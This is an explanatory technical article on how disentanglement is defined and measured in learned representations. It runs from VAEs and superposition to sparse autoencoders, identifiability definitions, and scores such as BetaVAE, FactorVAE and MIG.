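# Evaluating disentanglement in learned representations and in sparse decompositions of neural activations

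## Learned representations, sparse features and what is being tested

A representation is a list of numbers that a model computes from an input, such as an image or a sentence, and uses in place of the input. Researchers call a representation disentangled when different parts of it correspond to different underlying properties of the data, so that someone could read or change one property without affecting the others. The idea developed in work on images. In the 2020s, researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs, applied it to language models, mostly through a tool called the sparse autoencoder. Evaluating disentanglement means checking whether the parts correspond to the properties.

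### Factors, latents and activations

A computer stores a picture of a red square in the upper left corner of a white canvas as thousands of pixel values, but the object's shape, colour and position determine them all. These few quantities are the factors. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual assumption as a two-step process, in which a source first draws values for the factors and then produces the observation from them. An encoder is a function that works in the other direction, mapping the picture to a short vector whose coordinates are called latents. Ideally, one latent changes with the colour and with nothing else. In an entangled representation, moving the square to the right would change every latent a little, and recovering its colour would require combining several of them.

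Text can also vary in one factor while others stay fixed. "The critics adored the film" and "The critics adore the film" both have positive sentiment and differ only in tense. Tense and sentiment are concepts, meaning properties of an input that people have named, and they serve as the factors when studying a language model. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) used a grammar with random choices to generate 382,884 training sentences, each labeled for voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other).

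A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). An encoder for a language model usually takes the activations at one layer as input, rather than the raw text.

### Variational autoencoders and images with known factors

Most early work on disentanglement used the variational autoencoder, or VAE. Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, describe it as two coupled models, an encoder and a decoder. For each image the encoder outputs a mean and a variance for every latent. The decoder receives a random draw from those distributions and tries to rebuild the image. Training maximises

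$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

where $x$ is the image, $z$ the vector of latents, $q(z|x)$ the encoder's distribution and $p(x|z)$ the decoder's. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second is a penalty on the distance between the encoder's distribution and a fixed reference distribution $p(z)$ in which all latents are independent of one another. An ordinary VAE has $\beta = 1$, and a larger $\beta$ presses harder towards independence.

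Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2016), in *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning*, tried this on 737,280 small black-and-white pictures of a heart, an oval or a square, covering every combination of 32 horizontal positions, 32 vertical positions, 6 sizes and 40 rotations. They gave the VAE ten latents and no labels. With $\beta = 4$, one latent tracked horizontal position, another vertical position and a third size. Two more together encoded rotation, roughly as its sine and cosine, and the remaining five carried almost no information. They left discrete factors, such as shape, to later work. With $\beta = 0$, the same network learned a dense, entangled code. They also noticed that the entangled models often produced the sharpest pictures. Reconstruction quality was therefore a poor guide to disentanglement, which needed its own measure.

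Such a measure is hard to build for photographs because nobody has a list of the factors behind a photograph or their values. According to *Disentangling by Factorising* (Kim and Mnih, 2018), the only option for such images was to vary one latent at a time and inspect the decoder's output, which is slow and subjective. With synthetic images, the researcher knows every factor's value and can hold one factor fixed while the rest vary. Kim and Mnih created a test set of 3D scenes with four object shapes, eight sizes, fifteen orientations, and ten colours each for the floor, the wall and the object. *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations* (2024) notes that each of the 480,000 combinations appears exactly once, so knowing one factor's value doesn't help predict another's.

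Kim and Mnih concede that a definition which pairs one latent with one factor does not allow for factors that correlate or form hierarchies, and that it suits synthetic data better than most realistic data. Text has both kinds of factors. Its topics form hierarchies, since a sentence about a pig is also about a mammal, and topic correlates with sentiment, since some subjects attract more complaints than others.

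### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Neurons in a language model mostly don't correspond to single concepts, although they are the obvious place to look for units that do. A neuron here is one coordinate of the activations in a layer whose nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

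The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than its activation space has dimensions. It assumes that the network represents each feature as a direction in that space, so that an activation vector is a sum of directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. A space of $m$ dimensions can hold only $m$ directions at right angles to one another, but the number that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with $m$. A network can use these extra directions, but they cause some interference, because one active feature then looks like faint activity in others. If each feature is rare, two of them seldom occur together, and a nonlinear function can filter out most of the faint signals.

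Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated the effect in a very small network. It compresses a vector $x$ of $n$ features into $m$ dimensions and then tries to rebuild it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad y = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

Here ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The network had two dimensions in which to represent five features of unequal importance. When the features were usually present, training gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent it kept all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon. In the pentagon arrangement, each of the two coordinates responds to several features, as a polysemantic neuron does. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026)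 analyses the case where all features are equally important. The represented features need not overlap unless there are more than $m$ of them. Beyond that point they must overlap, and the network may still leave out some of the $n$ features.

Earlier disentanglement research on images often assumed that a few important factors explain the data. Elhage and colleagues argued that if many rare, individually minor features matter jointly, there are too few coordinates for each feature to have its own, and superposition may be a major reason why disentanglement is hard. They were more confident that superposition would carry over from their toy models to real networks than that the pentagon arrangements of features would.

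Neurons can also become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues found polysemantic neurons even in networks they had trained to rule superposition out. They explain this with an example in which four features, A to D, are equally common and never occur together, each feature predicts a different next token, and the network has one neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its prediction evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires for both A and B, the network always splits its prediction evenly between two tokens, and the loss falls to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training to reduce this loss therefore favours the polysemantic neuron. This was a large part of why they stopped trying to build networks with monosemantic neurons and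 turned to decomposing the activations of ordinary networks.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that performs such a decomposition. It takes an activation vector $x$ with $n$ entries, and it has $M$ latents, where $M$ is usually much larger than $n$. In the notation of Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, the encoder and the decoder are

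$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ are what training adjusts, and $\sigma$ is ReLU in the basic design. The vector $f(x)$ holds the latents, nearly all of them zero for any one input. Each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is a direction in activation space, and the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is the sum of the columns whose latents are active, each multiplied by its latent's value, plus the offset. A feature is one latent together with the direction it writes. The standard loss is

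$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|f(x)\|_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the sum of the latents' values, is the sparsity penalty, and $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the first. It would be better to penalise the number of active latents directly, but that count changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient for training. Penalising the sum instead also penalises large values, which makes active latents systematically too small.

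Several variants try to remove this defect or others:

- **TopK**, from Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, keeps the $k$ largest latents for each input and sets the rest to zero, which makes the penalty unnecessary. (BatchTopK applies the same rule to a whole batch of inputs, so that some inputs can use more latents than others.)
- **JumpReLU**, from Rajamanoharan and colleagues, gives every latent its own learned threshold, zeroes anything below it, and penalises the count of active latents by way of an approximate gradient.
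- **Matryoshka** SAEs, which *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) introduced, must reconstruct the activations from the first few latents alone, then from a larger initial block, and so on up to the full set, which pushes general features to the front and specific ones to the back.

The dictionaries can be very large. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and studied one with 4,096 features closely. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations.

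Researchers train SAEs to reconstruct activations accurately and sparsely, hoping that the features will be interpretable. But the loss has no term for concepts, so a low loss does not guarantee interpretable features. Gao and colleagues note that, in the extreme case, an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per input could reconstruct everything perfectly by covering the space with directions, yet reveal no structure. This is the same problem that Higgins and colleagues met with VAEs, and it means that SAEs need tests that are separate from the training objective.

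### Probes, and two questions about a feature

Many of those tests rely on a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a concept from activations or features. A typical probe for tense takes the activations $h$ for a sentence, computes $w \cdot h + b$, and converts the result into a probability that the sentence is in the past tense. The researcher fits $w$ and $b$ on labelled sentences and measures accuracy on others. Researchers keep probes simple because a powerful classifier could disentangle the concepts itself. Higgins and colleagues chose a linear classifier for their score for this reason.

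One way to test an SAE is to train a probe on very few of its latents. For each of 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, Gao and colleagues fitted a separate probe to every latent and kept the best result. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of tests for SAEs, first selects the latents whose average activity differs most between positive and negative examples, then trains a probe on those. If one latent is enough for high accuracy, the SAE has something close to a dedicated unit for the concept. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural, because a person chose the 61 tasks.

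A probe on a latent detects only correlation. Suppose the science articles in some collection of text are mostly cheerful. A latent that follows the science domain will then correlate with positive sentiment, and a probe on it will predict sentiment fairly well. Even without such a confound, Bricken and colleagues point out, an SAE is trained only on activations, so its features could in principle reflect patterns in the text that play no part in the network's output. They therefore tested both when a feature is active and how it affects the output. One feature responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature is active. When they ablated it, setting it to zero while the model ran, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text.

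Behind these checks are two separate questions:

1. Does the feature track one concept?
2. Does changing the feature change that concept and no other?

Correlations and probes help test whether a feature responds to only one concept. Testing whether changing the feature affects only that concept requires an intervention, in which the researcher sets the feature to a chosen value and checks that the target concept changes while the others do not. A feature could be active only on past-tense sentences and still make the model's output gloomier when its value is increased. This can happen because the encoder's weights determine when a feature is active, while the decoder's weights determine the direction it adds to the activations, and later layers may use that direction for more than one purpose. Mueller and colleagues found that features that responded to only one concept did not necessarily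 affect only that concept when changed.

Both questions are harder to answer for a language model than for a VAE trained on drawings of squares. The VAE learns its representation from scratch, on data whose factors the researcher chose, and a low score means that the representation failed to separate them. An SAE decomposes an already trained network, and Karvonen and colleagues note that no ground-truth labels exist for a language model's internal features. Elhage and colleagues could not settle on a satisfactory definition of a feature. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether networks are fundamentally composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. Labelled sentences like those Mueller and colleagues generate supply known concepts, but these are properties of the text rather than of the network. If no single SAE feature corresponds to tense,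 the SAE may have split a feature that the network represents as one, or the network may never have represented tense as a single feature.

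## What it means for a representation to be disentangled

Researchers have defined disentanglement in several ways, and a representation can satisfy one definition and fail another. For example, suppose a picture of an arrow on a white canvas has two factors: the arrow can point in any direction $\theta$ and can have any hue $c$ on a colour wheel, both measured in degrees from 0 to 360. Call the encoder's vector of latents a code. The code $(\theta, c)$ is disentangled under every definition below. Codes such as $(\theta + c,\ \theta - c)$ and $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta, c)$ satisfy some of the definitions but not others, as does even a code that is the same for every picture.

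### The informal idea

Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, described disentanglement without defining it formally. They observed that the factors behind real data tend to change independently, and that only a few change from one moment to the next. These factors interact in an image. For example, light falling on one object casts a shadow on another, and the shadow's outline can look like the edge of an object. A good representation would separate the factors.

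Bengio and colleagues distinguished disentangling from invariance. An invariant feature stays the same when some factor changes, as a face recogniser's features might when the lighting changes, and so loses information about that factor. Bengio and colleagues recommended separating as many factors as possible and discarding as little information as is practical, because nobody knows in advance which factors later tasks will need.

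Disentanglement is usually summarized as the idea that a change in one factor should change one latent. Taken literally, this means that each factor is represented by a single number. Bengio and colleagues already expected exceptions, such as an object's position in space, which they thought a group of numbers should represent.

### Modularity, compactness and explicitness

In 2018, two groups independently split the informal idea of disentanglement into nearly the same three criteria. *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss* (Ridgeway and Mozer, 2018) calls a code modular if each latent carries information about at most one factor, compact if each factor uses only one latent or a few, and explicit if a simple function, such as a linear one, can compute the factors from the code. *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations* (Eastwood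 and Williams, 2018) calls its versions disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. Its ideal code is a reordered and rescaled copy of the factors, and any spare latents should carry no information about the factors.

A code can meet some of these criteria without meeting the others. For example, a linear function can recover both factors from $(\theta + c,\ \theta - c)$, since half the sum of the two latents is $\theta$ and half the difference is $c$. The code is therefore explicit, but it is neither modular nor compact because each latent depends on both factors. *A Category-theoretical Meta-analysis of Definitions of Disentanglement* (Zhang and Sugiyama, 2023) gives the reverse example of a code that never changes, which is perfectly modular but useless. Training can also improve one criterion while worsening another. Ridgeway and Mozer trained VAEs on pictures of video game characters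 that varied in seven factors, including hair, armour and weapon. As they raised $\beta$, the weight on the VAE's independence penalty, modularity improved and explicitness got worse.

Compactness is the disputed criterion. Ridgeway and Mozer would drop it from the definition, and they use direction as an example. If a single latent stores $\theta$, arrows at 1° and 359° get values at opposite ends of the scale although they look almost identical. The pair $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ gives them similar values but requires a second latent. They add that forcing a network to find a minimal code can leave training stuck in a poor solution. Eastwood and Williams keep compactness as a criterion, which they call completeness, but concede that a single latent with a bell-shaped reference distribution can't represent a circular factor accurately. When they trained models on pictures of a teapot, several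 latents resembled the sine and cosine of its horizontal angle. A code can therefore lack compactness because of the shape of a factor, even if it separates that factor cleanly from the others.

A different difficulty with explicitness is that it depends on what reads the code. Ridgeway and Mozer compare two codes that each carry exactly one bit about a two-valued factor. A straight line separates the two values in only one of the codes, so a linear probe finds the bit only in that one. They conclude that explicitness depends on what later stages of processing do with the code. In a language model, those stages would be the model's own later layers, which a researcher's probe may not resemble.

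Zhang and Sugiyama also argue that modularity and explicitness define disentanglement, though they count a code as explicit if any function, linear or not, can recover the factors from it. They prove that if a code has both properties, each factor has its own decoder that needs only that factor's part of the code. But such decoders can also exist when the code is not modular. For example, if an encoder writes both direction and colour, $(\theta, c)$, into each of two blocks of latents, one decoder can read direction perfectly from the first block and another can read colour perfectly from the second. Accurate decoding is therefore weak evidence of modularity. Zhang and Sugiyama test modularity directly by holding one factor fixed, varying all the others, and checking whether the fixed factor's part of the code stays constant.

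Even a modular and explicit code can be awkward to change. In another of their examples, one factor appears twice, as in $(\theta, \theta, c)$. If the two copies disagree, the code corresponds to no picture. The pair $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ has the same problem. An arrow at 90° has the code $(0, 1)$, and raising the first latent alone to 1 gives $(1, 1)$, which is not on the circle and matches no direction. Changing the direction properly requires changing both latents together.

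### Symmetries of the world

Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, start from changes to the world instead of a list of factors. The arrow can be turned without changing its colour and recoloured without changing its direction. Higgins and colleagues call such changes symmetry transformations. The turns, recolourings and their combinations form a group, so doing one after another gives a transformation in the group, and each can be undone by a transformation in the group. The group is a direct product of two subgroups, $G = G_{\text{turn}} \times G_{\text{colour}}$, so every transformation is a turn combined with a recolouring, and their order makes no difference.

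Let $w$ be a state of the world and $F(w)$ the code that results from drawing that state and encoding the picture. The representation is disentangled with respect to this split if it meets three conditions:

1. Every transformation $g$ of the world has a counterpart that acts on codes.
2. The counterpart matches the original, so that $g \cdot F(w) = F(g \cdot w)$. Encoding the arrow and then applying the counterpart of a 10° turn gives the same code as turning the arrow by 10° and then encoding it.
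3. The space of codes splits into subspaces, one for each subgroup, and each subgroup changes only its own subspace.

Under this definition, no representation can disentangle the rotation of a solid object in three dimensions into turns about three separate axes. A 90° turn about one axis followed by a 90° turn about another leaves the object in a different orientation from the same two turns in the opposite order, so the group of rotations is not a direct product of turns about the three axes. Rotation as a whole does separate from colour, so Higgins and colleagues would give all rotations one subspace and colour another.

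The subspace for a factor can have any number of dimensions, since the conditions restrict only which transformations affect it. Even the flat arrow needs two dimensions for its direction if each turn is to act on the code as a linear map. Suppose the arrow turns in steps of 10°. A linear map on a single latent multiplies it by a fixed number, and 36 steps must return the latent to its starting value. The only real numbers that do this are 1 and −1, so the latent can take at most two values, too few for 36 directions. With two latents, $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, each step rotates the point by 10°, and 36 steps return it to its starting position.

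Higgins and colleagues call representations with this extra property linear disentangled representations. In their example, an object on a grid has a horizontal position, vertical position and colour that all wrap around, and the representation uses two real dimensions for each. They trained a variant of the VAE on pictures of this grid world. It learned one latent for each property, and a step in the world changed the corresponding latent by a roughly constant amount. The representation approximately satisfied the general definition but not the linear one, and it did not preserve the wraparound.

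The definition doesn't require the subspaces to line up with individual latents. In the code $(\theta + c,\ \theta - c)$, turning the arrow moves the code along the direction $(1, 1)$ and recolouring it moves the code along $(1, -1)$. These are separate subspaces, so the code meets the definition even though neither latent is modular. Similarly, a language model's activations could be disentangled even if all its neurons are polysemantic, provided that the concepts don't outnumber the dimensions, as they do under superposition. A method such as an SAE would still have to find the directions that correspond to the concepts.

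Zhang and Sugiyama point out that a constant code also satisfies the three conditions in Higgins and colleagues' definition, since "do nothing" can serve as the counterpart of every transformation. Higgins and colleagues write that their definition, like earlier ones, calls for the code to contain information about all the factors, but the three conditions don't enforce this. Zhang and Sugiyama suggest requiring that different transformations of the world have different effects on the code, or, more strongly, that the factors can be recovered from it.

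### Recovering the factors up to an allowed map

Research on identifiability asks whether an encoder recovers the true factors and which differences from them are harmless. Write $z = (z_1, \dots, z_d)$ for the factors, $g$ for the process that turns them into an observation, $f$ for the encoder and $\hat z = f(g(z))$ for the latents. (In the VAE's training objective, $z$ stood for the latents.) As Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, state the definition, the encoder identifies the factors up to a class of maps $\mathcal{G}$ if

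$$f \circ g = h \quad \text{for some } h \in \mathcal{G}$$

In other words, generating an observation and then encoding it must amount to applying one of the allowed maps to the factors. Three classes are standard:

- Permutation with rescaling allows $h(z) = PDz$, where the diagonal matrix $D$ multiplies each factor by a nonzero constant and $P$ reorders them. The arrow's code could be $(-2c,\ 3\theta)$.
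- Elementwise nonlinear maps allow each latent to be a smooth, invertible function of one factor, again in any order. An example is $(c^3, \theta^2)$, which is invertible because neither angle is ever negative.
- Affine maps allow $h(z) = Az + b$ with any invertible matrix $A$.

The first two classes keep every latent tied to one factor. The affine class does not, because $A$ can be any invertible matrix and can therefore mix the factors. For example, the code $(\theta + c,\ \theta - c)$ belongs to this class. Turning the arrow by 10° changes both latents by 10. Changing either latent alone also changes both factors. Raising the first by 10, for instance, turns the arrow by 5° and shifts its colour by 5° on the colour wheel. A linear probe could still read either factor perfectly. A theorem that guarantees recovery up to affine maps therefore guarantees that linear probes can work, but not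 that each latent corresponds to one factor.

Mixing of this kind isn't always the encoder's fault. Eastwood and Williams describe data that depend on a linear combination of factors whose joint distribution looks the same from every angle, as it does for two independent normal variables with equal variance. The data then contain no trace of where the original axes were, and the factors are recoverable only up to a rotation. Informativeness still makes sense in that case, but disentanglement and completeness depend on an arbitrary choice of axes. (The section on causal representation learning covers a more general impossibility theorem.)

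### More latents than factors

All three classes assume as many latents as factors. SAEs don't fit this assumption, since their dictionaries are large and nobody knows the number of factors. Joshi and colleagues extend the definition by letting the researcher select. Let $S$ be a set of factors. The encoder identifies $S$ up to $\mathcal{G}$ if there is a set $T$ of latents, equal in number to the factors in $S$, such that

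$$\hat z_T = h(z_S) \quad \text{for some } h \in \mathcal{G}$$

where $\hat z_T$ and $z_S$ are the selected latents and factors. The definition ignores all other latents. It also covers encoders with too few latents, for which $S$ can't include every factor.

The table compares the definitions on six codes for the arrow. "Recoverable" means that some function, linear or not, computes both factors from the code. The last column gives the narrowest standard class that fits the code, or the factors that the extended definition counts as individually identified.

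| Code | Modular | Compact | Recoverable | Symmetry definition | Identified up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(-2c,\ 3\theta)$ | yes | yes | yes | yes | permutation with rescaling |
| $(c^3,\ \theta^2)$ | yes | yes | yes | yes | elementwise nonlinear |
| $(\theta + c,\ \theta - c)$ | no | no | yes | yes | affine |
| $(\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta,\ c)$ | yes | no | yes | yes | colour only |
| $(\theta,\ c + \theta^2)$ | no | no | yes | no | direction only |
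| $(0,\ 0)$ | yes | no | no | yes | neither factor |

The definitions differ most on the code $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta, c)$. Ridgeway and Mozer recommend this kind of code for directions, and it satisfies the symmetry definition. Under the extended identifiability definition, however, it recovers only colour, because neither $\cos\theta$ nor $\sin\theta$ determines $\theta$ by itself. Joshi and colleagues call such codes distributed. If an SAE represents a concept jointly through several latents, a test for one latent per concept will miss the concept even though no information has been lost.

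The extended definition can also be too lenient. Consider the code $(\theta,\ c,\ \theta + c,\ \theta - c)$. The encoder passes because the first two latents recover both factors exactly, even though the other two are mixtures. Eastwood and Williams would score it lower because they want spare latents to be dead. If a researcher sets the first latent to zero, $\theta$ can still be recovered from the last two, and a network that reads them may behave the same as before. A large dictionary can therefore contain a latent that matches a concept perfectly but has little effect on that concept when changed. But requiring spare latents to be dead would be unreasonable for an SAE, because latents that match nothing on a researcher's short list of concepts may track concepts that are not on the list.

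### Which factors belong on the list

Each of these definitions requires someone to choose a list of factors, or a division of the world's transformations, to compare the representation with. Higgins and colleagues acknowledge this. In their grid world, horizontal and vertical movements can be treated as two subgroups or as one. A representation with a single two-dimensional subspace for position may be entangled under the finer division but disentangled under the coarser one. Some divisions are mathematically valid but unnatural, such as one that mixes changes of position with changes of colour. Higgins and colleagues hope that an agent could discover the natural division by acting in the world and seeing which properties change together. *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (2019) goes further and states that such interaction is necessary.

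Do and Tran (2019), in *Theory and Evaluation Metrics for Learning Disentangled Representations*, object that the three-part view works only if the researcher knows every factor that generates the data. A latent can capture all the information about one labelled factor and none about the others, and still encode an unlabelled factor. For example, in text labelled only for tense and sentiment, a latent could encode both sentiment and sentence length without any penalty.

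Their own definition closes this gap. A latent is fully disentangled with respect to a factor if it shares no information with the other latents, and if the latent and the factor each determine the other exactly:

$$I(\hat z_i;\ \hat z_{\neq i}) = 0, \qquad I(\hat z_i;\ z_k) = H(\hat z_i, z_k)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount of information one variable gives about another, and $H$ is entropy, the total information in the variables. Do and Tran note that real factors are usually correlated, as beards and short hair are in pictures of men, and that independent latents can hardly match several correlated factors at once. They suggest isolating the factors and learning them one at a time. Zhang and Sugiyama also object that definitions based on mutual information treat the distribution of the factors as fixed, although it may differ between training and testing.

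A list can also contain more factors than the world has ways to vary. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with an electrical circuit in which current flows through a resistor. Instruments can measure four quantities separately: the ambient temperature $T$, the resistance $R$, the current $I$ and the voltage $V$. But two physical laws connect them:

$$R = R_0\big(1 + \alpha(T - T_0)\big), \qquad V = IR$$

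where $R_0$ is the resistance at a reference temperature $T_0$ and $\alpha$ describes the material. Take a resistor with $R_0 = 100$ ohms and $\alpha = 0.004$ per degree. At 25 degrees above the reference temperature its resistance is 110 ohms, and a current of 0.1 amperes then implies 11 volts. Once temperature and current are fixed, nothing else is free. The four quantities have two degrees of freedom, or an effective dimensionality of two, which Joshi and colleagues define as the number of factors minus the number of independent constraints.

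An encoder that outputs only $(T, I)$ omits two of the four listed quantities but loses no information, because the laws determine the other two. An encoder that outputs all four is also correct. If an unsupervised method finds a feature that tracks voltage, Joshi and colleagues count it as a genuine discovery, even though current and resistance determine the voltage. The appropriate list depends on what the representation is for, so one cannot choose it by inspecting the representation alone.

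The circuit also limits what an intervention can test. Zhang and Sugiyama's check for modularity assumes that every combination of factor values is possible, but the voltage in this circuit can't change while the current and resistance stay the same. A researcher could set a voltage feature to a new value and leave the other three features alone, but the resulting code would describe a circuit that can't exist. Concepts that form hierarchies, such as "pig" and "mammal", have similar constraints, so a test can't fairly require a "pig" feature to add pigs to a sentence while leaving the "mammal" feature off.

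## Scores that compare a representation with known factors

When researchers know the value of each chosen factor for every input, they can score a representation against those factors. One way is to hold one factor fixed and check which latents stay constant. Another is to build a table of how strongly each latent relates to each factor, then reduce it to one number. A few simpler scores come from matching latents to factors by correlation or fitting a linear probe.

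All of these scores use only the encoder's output. The researcher may control the factors by choosing which images to encode but never changes a latent, so the scores test only whether latents track factors.

Below, $z_1, \dots, z_K$ are the factors and $\hat z_1, \dots, \hat z_L$ are the latents. For a VAE, most implementations set each latent's value to the mean of its distribution.

### Holding one factor fixed

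Take a batch of pictures in which the object's colour is always red while its shape, size and position vary. A latent that encodes only colour will have the same value throughout the batch. The BetaVAE score, which Higgins and colleagues introduced with the β-VAE (a VAE with $\beta > 1$), tests whether a classifier can tell from the latents which factor was fixed. Locatello and colleagues compute it like this:

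1. Choose a factor and a value at random, and draw two batches of 64 images that all share that value.
2. Encode the images, pair each image in one batch with an image in the other, and take the absolute difference between their latents.
3. Average the 64 differences. The result is a vector with one entry per latent, and its label is the index of the fixed factor.
4. Collect 10,000 such vectors, train a linear classifier to predict the label, and measure its accuracy on 5,000 new ones.

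A score of 1 means the classifier always identifies the fixed factor. Guessing would give $1/K$, so Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Disentanglement*, suggest rescaling the accuracy to start near zero.

A perfect score doesn't require each factor to have its own latent, because a linear classifier can combine several latents. Worse, Kim and Mnih found that a representation can score perfectly with one factor missing altogether. They trained a β-VAE on the pictures of hearts, ovals and squares, and it encoded horizontal position, vertical position and size but not rotation. It still scored 100 per cent on those four factors, because the classifier could identify rotation as the fixed factor whenever none of the three latents stayed constant.

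Their replacement, the FactorVAE score, rules out this process of elimination by giving the classifier only the index of the stillest latent:

1. Encode a large random sample of images and record the variance of each latent. Discard any latent that hardly varies.
2. Draw a batch of images that share one value of one factor. Divide each latent's variance within the batch by its variance in the full sample.
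3. Record the latent with the smallest ratio, together with the fixed factor, as one vote.
4. After many votes, let $V_{ik}$ be the number of batches in which factor $k$ was fixed and latent $i$ varied least. For each latent, predict the factor with the most votes, $\arg\max_k V_{ik}$. The score is the accuracy of these predictions on new batches.

The division in step 2 makes the result independent of each latent's units, and a majority vote has no training settings to tune. In the example with the missing rotation, all three latents vary when rotation is fixed, so which one gets the vote is random. Most of each latent's votes still come from its own factor, so the prediction is wrong whenever rotation is fixed. With four factors chosen equally often, the score is 0.75.

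Researchers choose the sample sizes. Locatello and colleagues use 10,000 images for the overall variances, batches of 64 and a variance threshold of 0.05, and *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding* (2020) describes the same settings. Locatello and colleagues train on 10,000 votes. *Hyperprior Induced Unsupervised Disentanglement of Latent Representations* (2018) used 5,000 images, batches of 200 and 800 votes.

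The FactorVAE score depends only on which latent varies least when a factor is fixed. Several latents can share a factor without lowering the score. A latent can also respond to a second factor without lowering the score, as long as it still varies least when its main factor is fixed. The BetaVAE score can also fail to detect mixing. Carbonneau and colleagues found that it remained perfect even when every latent was an equal mix of two factors.

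Both scores need many inputs that share one factor's value while everything else varies, so they suit synthetic images best. (The interventional robustness score, which the section on causal representation learning covers, also fixes factors.)

### Gaps in a table: MIG and SAP

The next group of scores requires only the value of every factor for a sample of inputs. Each score is calculated from a table with one row per latent and one column per factor, where each entry measures how much the latent reveals about the factor. Disentanglement concerns how many factors one latent carries, which can be read across a row, and completeness concerns how many latents share one factor, which can be read down a column. Locatello and colleagues stress that filling in the table and summarising it are separate choices, and they computed hybrid scores by combining one score's table with another's way of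 summarising it.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, fill the table with mutual information. Their mutual information gap, or MIG, compares the two best latents for each factor:

$$\mathrm{MIG} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{I(\hat z_{a};\, z_k) - I(\hat z_{b};\, z_k)}{H(z_k)}$$

Here $\hat z_a$ and $\hat z_b$ are the latents with the highest and second-highest mutual information with $z_k$. Dividing by the factor's entropy puts all factors on a scale from 0 to 1. For example, a shape factor with four equally common values has an entropy of 2 bits. A latent that reveals only which of two pairs the shape belongs to provides 1 bit, so its entry is 0.5.

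Chen and colleagues considered using only the best latent's information, which would miss two defects. Latents that are rotated relative to the factors may each still carry a fair amount of information about several factors, and further latents may redundantly encode a factor that one latent already encodes well. In the arrow example, the code $(\theta + c,\ \theta - c)$ gets a MIG of 0 when direction and colour are independent and uniform, because its two latents are equally informative about each factor.

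A perfect MIG means that, for every factor, one latent determines its value and no other latent carries any information about it. The relationship can have any shape, since mutual information doesn't depend on whether a latent stores $\theta$ or $\theta^2$. But MIG does not fall when the same latent is the best one for two factors. *FAVAE* (2019) reports that strong regularisation (a large $\beta$) could gather all the factors into a single latent and still produce a high MIG. The researchers had to exclude such cases from their experiments.

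Two later scores address this gap. MIG-sup takes the difference along each row, between the two factors that a latent is most informative about. JEMMIG replaces the difference in the formula with

$$H(z_k, \hat z_a) - I(z_k;\hat z_a) + I(z_k;\hat z_b)$$

where lower is better. The first two terms cancel only if the factor and its best latent determine each other exactly, which is also the condition in Do and Tran's definition of disentanglement.

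Mutual information is simple to define but awkward to estimate. A common approach is to cut the range of each latent into bins and count how often each bin $i$ occurs together with each factor value $j$:

$$I = \sum_{i,j} P(i,j)\,\log\frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}$$

Locatello and colleagues use 20 bins and 10,000 images. Carbonneau and colleagues point out that the result depends on the number of bins. It also depends on whether the latents are means or random draws from the encoder's distributions. Chen and colleagues used draws, while Locatello and colleagues used means. *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (2026) reports both versions, with a lower MIG for the draws, which contain added noise.

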